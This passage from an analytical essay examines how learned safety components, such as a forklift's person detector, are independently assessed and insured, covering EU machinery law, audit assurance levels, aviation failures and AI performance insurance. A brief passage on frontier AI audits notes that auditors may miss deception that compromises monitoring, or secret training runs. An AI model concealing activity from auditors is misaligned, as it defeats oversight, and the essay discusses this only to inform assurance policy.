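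For the forklift, a reasonable-assurance opinion would be that the detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000 in this warehouse. A limited-assurance opinion would be that the assessor found no sign of a higher miss rate. The 60-trial test described earlier could support only the limited-assurance opinion, because a much worse detector would often pass it. A warehouse manager who sees a certificate may not know which kind of opinion it contains.

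### Compulsory assessment under EU machinery law

On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive as the EU law that determines when a machine needs independent assessment. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines and declare that they comply. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, which is an independent assessor. Manufacturers of products in Part B can do their own assessment only if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the law accepts as a way to show compliance.

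Part A has two entries on machine learning. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines with built-in systems that behave this way, but the notified body has to assess only those systems. The manufacturer can ask the notified body to examine a representative design, approve and monitor its quality system, or check each machine individually.

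The Commission can change the list after considering how likely harm is and how severe it would be, including how many people it could affect and whether they could recover. A serious risk is enough to put a product in Part B, but Part A requires a further reason, such as a lack of harmonised standards, repeated serious accidents, or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Outside scrutiny therefore depends on both how much harm a product could do and how well people understand it. But the list is coarse, so a detector on a slow cart faces the same procedures as one on a 20-tonne truck.

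Assessors and standards committees are still preparing for this work. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the notified bodies had set up a working group on AI-powered safety features. The standards bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines yet used AI-based safety systems. Participants at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) were concerned that existing standards only partly covered the new requirements, especially for AI and cybersecurity.

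### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The developers of the forklift's detector train it and fix its parameters before installing it, so it does not learn in the warehouse. Because the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", it is unclear whether such a detector belongs in Part A.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that a learned component needs independent assessment because the way it acquired its behaviour makes it hard to predict, whether or not it keeps learning. On this reading, even a network trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would need assessment by a notified body. Intertek is a testing and certification company that sells AI assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the paper cites no specific legal authority.

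Parts of the regulation fit a narrower reading better. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise over a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and to prevent dangerous changes that a machine makes to its own rules during a "learning phase". Both provisions seem to describe machines that keep learning after sale. However, the reasons for listing a product in Part A support a broader reading, because a frozen detector also lacks harmonised standards and established methods of risk assessment.

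In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), four manufacturers' associations, including the one for forklifts and other handling equipment, warned that manufacturers, authorities and notified bodies would interpret the entries differently, and that the interpretation affects how engineers design a machine's safety systems. They asked the Commission to delay compulsory assessment of AI until at least 24 months after its official guide had settled what the entries mean, but they did not argue that frozen models were exempt.

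The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that Annex I was already clear and that waiting for the guide could postpone assessment indefinitely. It said the regulation requires independent assessment whenever AI forms part of a safety function, which amounts to the broad reading. The associations dropped their request on AI in early 2026 without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

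The guide has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, but that the editors had not yet agreed on the draft on AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be binding, and the European Commission leaves binding interpretation to the Court of Justice.

For the forklift, the broad reading makes a notified body compulsory. Under the narrow reading, a detector that a supplier sells separately probably falls under the Part B entry for protective devices that detect people. The supplier would then need a notified body until harmonised standards covered learned detectors, because the Commission has confirmed that a lack of standards does not create an exemption. But if the truck's manufacturer develops the same detector and builds it in, no notified body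 may be needed, even though the detector could do the same harm, because Annex I does not list automated forklifts.

### The move out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also sets requirements for high-risk systems, including AI safety components in certain regulated products that need third-party assessment. Machinery was originally among those products, so a manufacturer could have had to satisfy both laws.

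*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, removed machinery from the direct scope of these requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council authorise it to adopt. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

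According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission presented the wider package as a way to simplify digital rules and make them more consistent. According to the preamble to the adopted law, the two regulations might overlap, and the specific nature of machinery justifies its own approach. The German machinery association, VDMA, supported the move but said during the negotiations that it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution.

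Ståhl and Romani (2026), two ETUC officials, set out the unions' objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that no one knows how completely its safeguards will carry over. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but they object that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

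The unions have a stronger case on content than on delay. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so the delay for machinery is short if the Commission meets its deadline. But a requirement to "reflect" the AI Act allows weaker wording.

The dispute about frozen models also matters in the imagined accident. The Machinery Regulation already requires some self-evolving systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. A frozen detector may not be covered. Even if it is, only authorities can request the data, so neither the driver nor a safety representative would have a right to see it. The new requirements could also exclude the detector, because they apply to high-risk systems, and that status depends partly on whether the product needs third-party assessment.

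### AI Assurance Levels

None of these laws specifies how deeply an assessor should be able to examine a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas a SIL depends on how much risk a safety function has to reduce.

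| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, selected documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, and internal safety cases | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
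| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They do not try to settle which risks should require which level.

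Several of the proposal's requirements would suit industrial components. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model in use is the one they examined. An assessor could do both for the forklift at modest cost. Audit findings come with stated assumptions and lapse when these no longer hold, so a new packing routine could suspend the forklift's approval. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. The proposal also warns against treating an evaluation of one part as a verdict on the whole, so an assessor would need to check that the truck stops as well as test the detector.

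The upper levels transfer less well because they are mainly meant to detect deception, such as a secret training run. A forklift manufacturer could hand over its one small model and all its training images. This would give the assessor much of the access that AAL-3 requires, but not the confidence that should come with it, because the assessor cannot tell from even a complete set of parameters which people the detector will miss.

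Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried out a simpler process on two tools, one that tags business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes the process, which combines a chart of responsibilities, interview questions for everyone involved, a grid for rating how well a system follows good practice, and a report template based on accounting. The researchers found early evidence that it was usable in both organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. Neither tool controls dangerous equipment, and this kind of test cannot show whether assessed systems later fail less often.

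### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had engaged QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about another 30% unclassified, and did not disclose these figures at the meeting where it presented its work for acceptance. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to that meeting, failed to read BAE Systems' reports, and later supported the safety case anyway. Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the aircraft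 was safe because it had flown for decades, which made the safety case seem like paperwork.

QinetiQ was a separate company, so it was as independent of the manufacturer as IEC 61508 requires at SIL 4. It could have found the open hazards by reading the reports. Its endorsement may even have done harm, because it allowed the ministry to believe that someone had checked the work.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

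US law allows the FAA to delegate parts of certification to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the FAA's behalf. The practical argument for this is that the FAA could not easily employ enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 under this arrangement. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials responsible for certification did not know about the change.

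An international panel of aviation authorities, in *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), found that the FAA had too little awareness of MCAS and too little involvement to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had come under undue pressure. FAA staff were freer to object than the Boeing employees who understood MCAS, but knew too little about it to do so.

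Learned components make it harder to keep an assessor informed. The change to MCAS was to a number that an engineer could have pointed out in a document. When developers retrain a detector, they may change millions of weights at once, and no one can tell from a list of the changes which ones matter.

### Competence, access and payment

QinetiQ was independent and could have read the reports, but did not do the work. At Boeing, the delegated staff had the competence and access but were not fully independent. An assessor needs competence, access and independence, and efforts to secure one can weaken another.

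Competent assessors are scarce because few people know both safety engineering and machine learning, as the ExamAI workshop found, and many of those who do presumably work for developers. EU law requires notified bodies to have staff with suitable knowledge and experience. The ETUC explains that a body can gain accreditation for AI even without harmonised standards. The process involves comparing its procedures with the state of the art, checking that its staff are competent, trying its methods on test models and gathering information from manufacturers that use AI, so future assessors learn partly from the companies they will judge.

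Payment creates a further conflict. The European Union bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their judgement, and from linking the pay of top managers or assessors to the number or results of assessments. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, so one with a reputation for refusing certificates could lose customers. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An insurer has a more direct reason to be strict, because it pays when its judgement is wrong.

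### How good an assessor has to be

The forklift's figures can be used to estimate what an assessor would have to achieve. For SIL 2, the earlier calculation allowed at most a 2% chance that the detector's assurance case was wrong. Suppose that one in ten cases submitted to an assessor is wrong, and that the assessor accepts every sound case and catches a fraction *c* of the wrong ones. Then

chance that an accepted case is wrong = 0.1(1 − *c*) ÷ [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *c*)]

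| Level | Highest tolerable chance that the case is wrong | Share of wrong cases the assessor must catch |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 20% | None |
| SIL 2 | 2% | 82% |
| SIL 3 | 0.2% | 98.2% |
| SIL 4 | 0.02% | 99.8% |

An assessor who catches nine wrong cases in ten would be good enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3. Using an assessor from another company instead of another department would help only if it raised that rate. The rate is also hard to measure, because a wrong approval may go unnoticed for years if the detector rarely fails.

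Two assessors who each caught 90% of wrong cases would together catch 99% if their errors were independent, which would satisfy SIL 3. But they may well overlook the same things if they have similar training, follow the same standard and rely on the developer's recordings. Knight and Leveson found such shared errors among programmers who had worked separately.

### What an assessor can learn about a learned component

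An assessor who repeats the developer's tests on the same recordings can find a counting error or a substituted model. But if the recordings show hardly anyone carrying a large box, the assessor will learn as little as the developer did about how the model performs on people who are. Inspecting the model's parameters does not provide that information either.

The assessor learns more from new tests, provided they differ from the developer's. At the miss rates in the earlier box-carrier example, the assessor would have about a 1.4% chance of seeing a miss in 200 new encounters with the usual mix of people, and about a 98% chance in 200 staged encounters with box carriers. However, the assessor would have to suspect that carrying a box might matter before staging the second test.

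An outside body with experience in many warehouses is more likely to think of difficult cases for a person detector than another department of the developer's company. Professional secrecy limits how openly its staff can share what they learned from one manufacturer's failures. Notified bodies agree on joint recommendations, however, and their working group on AI could add a list of difficult cases. Developers would then start to test for those cases themselves, and assessors would have to keep finding new ones.

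## The view that an insurer should stand behind the claim

An insurer that guarantees a person detector has to pay for its failures, whereas an assessor who wrongly approves one usually keeps the fee. Supporters of insurance-backed guarantees argue that this liability gives insurers a reason to measure how often a component fails, charge more to cover an unreliable one and refuse to cover the worst. A warehouse manager who can't judge a neural network could then compare what insurers charge to cover different suppliers' components.

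If the argument is right, scrutiny should also increase with the severity of a possible failure, even without a table of levels to require it. An insurer that could lose €10 million can afford to spend far more on checking a component than one that could lose €10,000.

### Inspection and insurance for steam boilers

Steam boilers were a dangerous new technology in the nineteenth century. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports 209 recorded deaths from British boiler explosions in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Many owners did not understand their boilers, and it was not unusual for operators to put bricks on a safety valve to raise the pressure.

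In 1855, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected its members' boilers but did not insure them. Some owners were dissatisfied because the association lost no money when a boiler it had inspected blew up. From 1859, rival companies sold inspection and insurance together. The association objected that insurance would "induce a carelessness" among owners. Economists now call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. But the association was losing business to the insurers, and in 1864 it began to offer its own guarantee.

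American businessmen adopted the combination of inspection and insurance in 1866, when they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. According to the company, now called HSB, the founders expected inspections to make boilers safer. They expected insurance to give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected, and to guarantee the quality of the inspections. The company's specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers soon became widely used standards.

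The business's finances supported this reasoning. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for actuaries on Hartford's fiftieth anniversary, estimated that inspection took about half of all premiums. Fitch warned that an insurer that tried to save on inspection risked a proportionally much larger rise in losses. Over ten years, inspectors had found nearly 1.7 million defects, just over a tenth of them dangerous.

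Fitch gives a formula for the annual premium in dollars. For *N* boilers and *M* thousand dollars of cover, it is

premium = 25*N* + *L* + 2*M* + 0.10*NM*

where *L* adjusts for the inspectors' travel. The first two terms pay for inspection and overheads, and the last two pay for losses. A factory with two boilers and $20,000 of cover would pay $50 plus the travel adjustment for the first part and $44 for the second.

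### The effect on explosions

No one has clearly established how many explosions this arrangement prevented. In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* carried Hartford's report that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had been damaged that month, and only slightly. But Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, cites Hartford's own records of 170 explosions across the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people. HSB puts the rate in the 1850s at almost one explosion every four days, or about 90 a year. The national total had nearly doubled, but the number of boilers had also grown, and neither figure is a rate per boiler.

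Deaths from boiler explosions in Britain fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 31 a year between 1882 and 1885, even though the use of steam power grew quickly. Bartrip thinks private inspection may have contributed, but so may stronger steel, better riveting, more careful operators, improved medical treatment and a new law on employers' liability. In 1870, inspectors visited fewer than one British boiler in five, and witnesses told Parliament that the firms that paid for inspection were the ones that already maintained their boilers well.

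The history of American steamboats shows why safety gains should not be credited to any one measure. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* found that an 1852 safety law reduced explosions dramatically at first, but boilers had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning. Government research on boilers may have helped more than the rules did.

Bartrip also describes two limits on the insurers' influence. Insurers could refuse to renew a dangerous boiler's policy but could not shut the boiler down, and some owners kept using rejected boilers, sometimes with disastrous results. Many owners also bought a token policy, perhaps for £100, to get a cheap inspection. With so little money at stake, the insurer sometimes did not bother to inspect.

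The best evidence for boiler insurance is therefore the inspectors' record of dangerous defects, which owners could repair before the boiler burst. Inspectors could recognize a defect such as a corroded plate because corrosion is visible and engineers know that it weakens the plate. A detector's weights show no such defects, so an insurer has to judge a learned component mainly by its past performance.

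### How Munich Re's performance guarantee works

HSB has belonged to the German company Munich Re since 2009, according to HSB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Munich Re is a reinsurer, a company that mainly insures other insurers. It issued its first policy on an AI model, a fraud detector, in 2018, and now sells this kind of cover under the name aiSure. The most relevant version backs the guarantee that a supplier gives its customers. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a guarantee that a model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions.

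The supplier and insurer first agree on a performance measure, a threshold and the uses the guarantee covers. In Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*, Michael Berger, who leads Munich Re's AI insurance team, explains that the company works out with the supplier where the model performs robustly. Munich Re does not guarantee performance outside those uses. For the forklift, the agreement might name one type of truck, one kind of warehouse and a minimum lighting level.

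Munich Re then examines how the supplier built the model and how it will maintain it. The risks it looks for include unrepresentative training data, changes in the data after installation, and weak procedures for updates and monitoring, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Insuring AI*, a presentation by Prosiegel, one of the company's underwriters, adds stress tests and checks on how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports that Munich Re has also moved into certification by taking a majority stake in the Swiss certifier CertX.

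Third, the insurer estimates the probability of each possible level of performance. A fraud detector that caught 99.2% of fraud last year will not catch exactly the same share next year. Prosiegel describes the insured risk as errors above expectation. The customer accepts the expected errors, and the insurer pays for any beyond those.

In an invented example, a detector faces 10,000 frauds a year, each costing €500 if it gets through. A 99% guarantee allows 100 misses. Suppose the insurer sees an 80% chance that the model meets the guarantee, a 15% chance of 50 misses too many, and a 5% chance of 200 too many. Then

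expected payment = €500 × (0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 200) = €8,750 a year

The insurer adds its costs and a margin to the expected payment to get the premium. A model whose results vary less would have a lower expected payment, and Munich Re sets the premium according to the model's quality and stability.

While the policy runs, the supplier records the model's predictions and compares them with what happened. If performance falls below the threshold, the guarantee pays out, and the customer does not have to prove legal fault. Berger says the payment depends on the size of the shortfall, which reduces the incentive to exaggerate a failure.

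This process resembles an independent assessor's work, but it produces a price. An insurer can cover a mediocre detector at a higher premium, whereas an assessor has to either accept or reject it.

### Estimating how often a model will be wrong

Munich Re has published some of the mathematics behind its estimates. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, a paper by researchers from Munich Re and the University of Oxford, describe a method for models that predict a number. The insurer sets a limit on the acceptable error and collects past cases that the developers did not use in training, for which the true values are known. If *k* of *n* past errors exceed the limit, then in the simplest case the estimated chance that the next one will is

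(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The extra one makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. Singh and colleagues prove that, averaged over all cases, this version of the method does not understate the true probability of failure, but the proof guarantees nothing about a particular battery or worker. Unlike the calculation that Braband and Schäbe proposed for safety integrity levels, the proof does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

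The method can also adjust for a change in the mix of inputs by giving more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. In the forklift example, the new packing routine raised box carriers from 0.1% to 1% of encounters, so each past encounter with a box carrier would count about ten times as much. The estimated miss rate would rise from one in 14,000 to one in 4,000 before anyone was hurt.

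This adjustment works only under two conditions. First, the past data must contain the kinds of input that have become more common, so the method could not predict misses of box carriers from recordings without box carriers. Second, the relation between inputs and correct answers must stay the same. Prosiegel calls a change in that relation concept drift. It can occur when fraudsters invent a new trick, so that transactions that used to be harmless no longer are.

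For generative AI built on another company's model, Munich Re says it may pause the guarantee, adjust the threshold or change the fee when performance changes. This protects the insurer and encourages the supplier to maintain its model, but customers could lose cover just when the model has become less reliable.

### The TWAICE battery guarantee

TWAICE, a company in Munich, sells software that estimates the state of health (roughly, how much of the original capacity remains) of lithium-ion batteries. To check a vehicle's battery by hand, a manufacturer has to remove it and test it in a plant or laboratory, which is slow and expensive. An accurate estimate makes most of these tests unnecessary.

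TWAICE began to guarantee the results of its battery analysis in December 2022, with backing from a Munich Re subsidiary, according to electrive's *Twaice issues new guarantee on battery analysis findings* (2022). Berger told Carrier Management that the guarantee pays if the estimate is off by more than 2%. According to TWAICE and electrive, the customer then receives eight times what it paid for the analysis, although Carrier Management's article gives the payment as eight times the price of the battery. The guarantee covers only the estimate, whereas an earlier policy, described in TWAICE's *Munich Re Partnership* (2020), insured the batteries' performance.

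Suppose a customer pays €500 for an analysis, and laboratory tests of 999 batteries found nine estimates outside the 2% limit. Singh and colleagues' formula gives a failure probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the insurer pays €4,000 for each failure, its expected cost is €40 per analysis. If the true failure rate is 2%, the insurer pays twice as much as it expected, but it can learn this from the claims within months and raise the price, provided customers test enough batteries to notice the failures.

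The guarantee suits a battery estimate because the measure is clear, a laboratory can settle disputes, and failures are common enough to count. But the payment depends on the price of the software, not the harm, so it is still €4,000 if a wrong estimate leaves a failing battery in a bus and the bus catches fire.

### The Mosaic partnership

In February 2026, the specialist insurer Mosaic began selling similar cover with Munich Re to AI suppliers worldwide. The initial limit is 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, described the terms in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. The parties set the threshold separately for each model. A supplier might promise, for example, that a quality-control system will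 detect 95% of defects or that a fraud detector will identify 98% of fraudulent transactions. Applicants must provide historical data comparing predictions with outcomes so that the insurer can judge whether the promise is realistic.

These thresholds are far below the forklift's. A detector that found 98% of people would miss one in 50, which is 200 times the miss rate allowed for the forklift.

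Munich Re's *aiSure* explains that AI insurance covers errors in daily business use, while casualty policies protect against catastrophic loss. It describes the cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events" that can add up to a large loss. The company with the longest experience of insuring AI performance therefore recommends the product for frequent, minor failures, whereas the highest assurance levels address rare, severe ones.

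### Paying for underperformance and paying for injury

A performance guarantee pays when a model's error rate is too high, whether or not anyone is hurt. Liability insurance pays when someone is hurt and the insured company is legally responsible, even if the model performed as well as promised. For example, a forklift detector that misses one person in 20,000 meets its SIL 2 target, so the performance guarantee would pay nothing if one of those misses killed a worker.

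Suppliers can guarantee a product that lives depend on. Munich Re backs a performance guarantee for SeismicAI, whose earthquake warnings are meant to help minimise loss of life. Munich Re also lists bodily injury among the losses that AI errors can cause, and it sells some liability cover. But *Insuring Generative AI* suggests that companies' existing general liability policies could cover injuries to bystanders caused by AI machinery.

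The forklift's detector would also be hard to cover with a performance guarantee because its misses are hard to observe. Fraud is usually discovered when a customer complains, but if the detector misses a worker who then steps aside, no one may realise it. The guarantee would require a second system or a person to check the recordings, and either could miss the same worker.

Needless stops are much easier to insure against than failures to detect a person. If a truck stops for a harmless object once an hour, its owner can count 2,000 such stops a year. At the SIL 2 limit, the same truck would miss a person about once in 500 years. A supplier could therefore insure its detector's effect on productivity long before an insurer had useful data on its effect on safety, and a buyer might mistake the productivity guarantee for a safety guarantee.

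### Why pricing weakens as losses become rarer and larger

Suppose that a failure at a chemical plant would cause €1 billion of damage. If its probability is one in a million a year, the expected loss is €1,000 a year. But if an insurer knows only that the probability is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ a year, the expected loss could be anywhere from €100 to €100,000 a year. The last column of the table gives the expected payment by an insurer that pays at most €15 million, which is the limit in the Mosaic partnership and 1.5% of the damage.

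| Probability per year | Expected damage per year | Expected payment with a €15 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | €100 | €1.50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | €1,000 | €15 |
| 10⁻⁵ | €10,000 | €150 |
| 10⁻⁴ | €100,000 | €1,500 |

The policy limit protects the insurer from ruin, but it also removes most of the insurer's reason to investigate. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴ rather than 10⁻⁶, expected damage is €99,000 a year higher. The insurer's expected payout rises by only €1,485 a year, which would pay for a day or two of an engineer's time. The Victorian insurers who did not inspect boilers insured for £100 faced a similar calculation.

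Insurers can use experience to correct the price of frequent losses, but not of rare ones. An insurer that expects 1,000 small losses a year and sees 2,000 knows within months that its estimate was wrong. If the plant has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, there is a 99.9% chance that ten years pass without one, so a clean record is little help in telling it apart from a plant that is a hundred times safer. The formula from Singh and colleagues has the same limit. Even with no past failures, it can't give a probability below 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so it takes about a million relevant cases to reach one in a million.

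An insurer that covered the whole €1 billion would have a stronger reason to investigate, but it would also need access to that sum for an expected loss of €1,000 a year. If keeping the money available cost 5% a year, that would come to €50 million a year for this plant alone. Insurers normally avoid such costs by pooling many risks, so that the same funds can support policies that are unlikely to produce claims at the same time.

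Pooling works badly if the insured systems share a learned component. For *n* similar policies whose losses have a correlation of *ρ*, the uncertainty in the average loss, as a share of the uncertainty in a single policy, is

√[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*]

With 1,000 independent policies, this is about 3%. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 32%, and adding more policies hardly lowers it. Munich Re itself describes AI errors as systematic, because a model keeps making a mistake until someone finds and corrects it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit.

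Boiler underwriters faced the same problem with the largest losses, even after fifty years of experience. Fitch could say which industries had more explosions, but he thought it impossible to gauge when a catastrophe would happen or what it would cost. He compared it to predicting earthquakes from past earthquakes. An explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, had killed 58 people in 1905, and Fitch thought a similar accident under a modern policy could easily exceed all previous losses. He included a small charge for catastrophes in his formula, but his main advice was to provide the best possible inspections.

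### AI exclusions in liability policies

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, from a company's general liability policy. Another removes only personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from coverage for products and completed work. An insurance lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

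It is unclear whether a person detector counts as generative AI. Lyons summarises the definition as a learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or "responses", including text, images and code. A forklift manufacturer would argue that a detector only classifies camera images, but an insurer facing a large claim might argue that a command to brake is a response.

Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of companies, have objected to broad exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI often just changes an existing risk and can't be separated from the other causes of a loss. If a forklift hits a worker, the detector, a worn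 brake and a badly placed rack may all have contributed. An exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI could leave the company without cover for an accident its policy would otherwise have paid for.

Marsh has a commercial interest in this, since its clients want broad cover. But the exclusions also count against the idea that whoever pays for failures will measure them, because excluding failures costs an insurer less than finding out how likely they are. Lyons compares the exclusions to those that insurers introduced for hacking and data breaches about twenty years ago, before a market in dedicated cyber insurance developed. The same could happen with AI, but cyber insurers had many small and medium losses to learn from.

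### What a large fleet can teach an insurer

Self-driving taxis have begun to provide such data. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and the taxi company Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human-driver benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims. Waymo's vehicles had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

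Waymo's participation calls for some caution, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with twice as many claims, the vehicles would still have had far fewer than human drivers. An insurer could use these figures to price cover for ordinary collisions without knowing how the driving software works.

The study provides much less evidence about deaths. American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so human drivers would have caused about 0.3 deaths over the distance in the study. A record with no deaths would fit a system much safer than a human driver or one somewhat more dangerous.

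The pattern is similar for the forklift. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each running 2,000 hours a year, would have at most 20 dangerous failures a year at the SIL 1 limit and two at the SIL 2 limit. If an insurer learned of every failure, it could distinguish these two rates within a few years. At the SIL 3 limit the fleet would have one failure in five years, and at the SIL 4 limit one in 50 years, and by then the developers would have replaced the detector many times. Insurance can therefore provide useful evidence at the lower levels, where the requirements are least strict, and for large fleets.

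### Companies that cannot pay

The law normally encourages a company to prevent harm by making it pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this fails if the possible damage is greater than the company's assets. A company with €10 million in assets loses the same amount whether it causes €10 million of damage or €1 billion, so it has too little reason to take care. It also has too little reason to buy full liability insurance, since much of the cover would be for damage it couldn't pay for anyway.

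Suppose such a company could install a safeguard that reduces the yearly probability of a €1 billion accident from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The safeguard costs €20,000 a year and reduces the expected damage by €99,000 a year. But the company's own expected loss falls by only €990, so the safeguard looks like a waste of money to the company.

Compulsory insurance for the full amount could correct this. An insurer that knew about the safeguard could reduce the premium by up to €99,000, so the company would gain by installing it. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the safeguard works. If the premium is the same either way, the company saves nothing by being careful, and the insurance also protects the company's remaining €10 million. The Manchester association had feared this moral hazard.

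Shavell's earlier paper *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) examines two remedies. The insurer can leave part of the loss with the customer or observe how much care the customer takes. The first helps little when the loss would bankrupt the customer anyway. The second worked for boilers because inspectors could see corrosion and overloaded valves. On the forklift, an insurer can check that a laser scanner is present and connected to the brake, so it could reasonably give a discount for one. Verifying that a retrained detector has become a hundred times safer is much harder.

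Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, argue that scholars have overstated how much insurers do to make their customers safer. Competition is one obstacle to doing more. An insurer that spends €200,000 on finding out which warehouse conditions cause missed detections has to recover the money through premiums. Once customers know the answer, they can fix the problem and move to a cheaper insurer that didn't pay for the research. An insurer can also profit from bad risks if it charges enough for them.

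### Nuclear liability

Since the 1950s, the nuclear power industry has faced potential losses too large for the ordinary insurance market. When the United States wanted private companies to build reactors, insurers would provide only about $60 million of liability cover for each. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government indemnity and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two.

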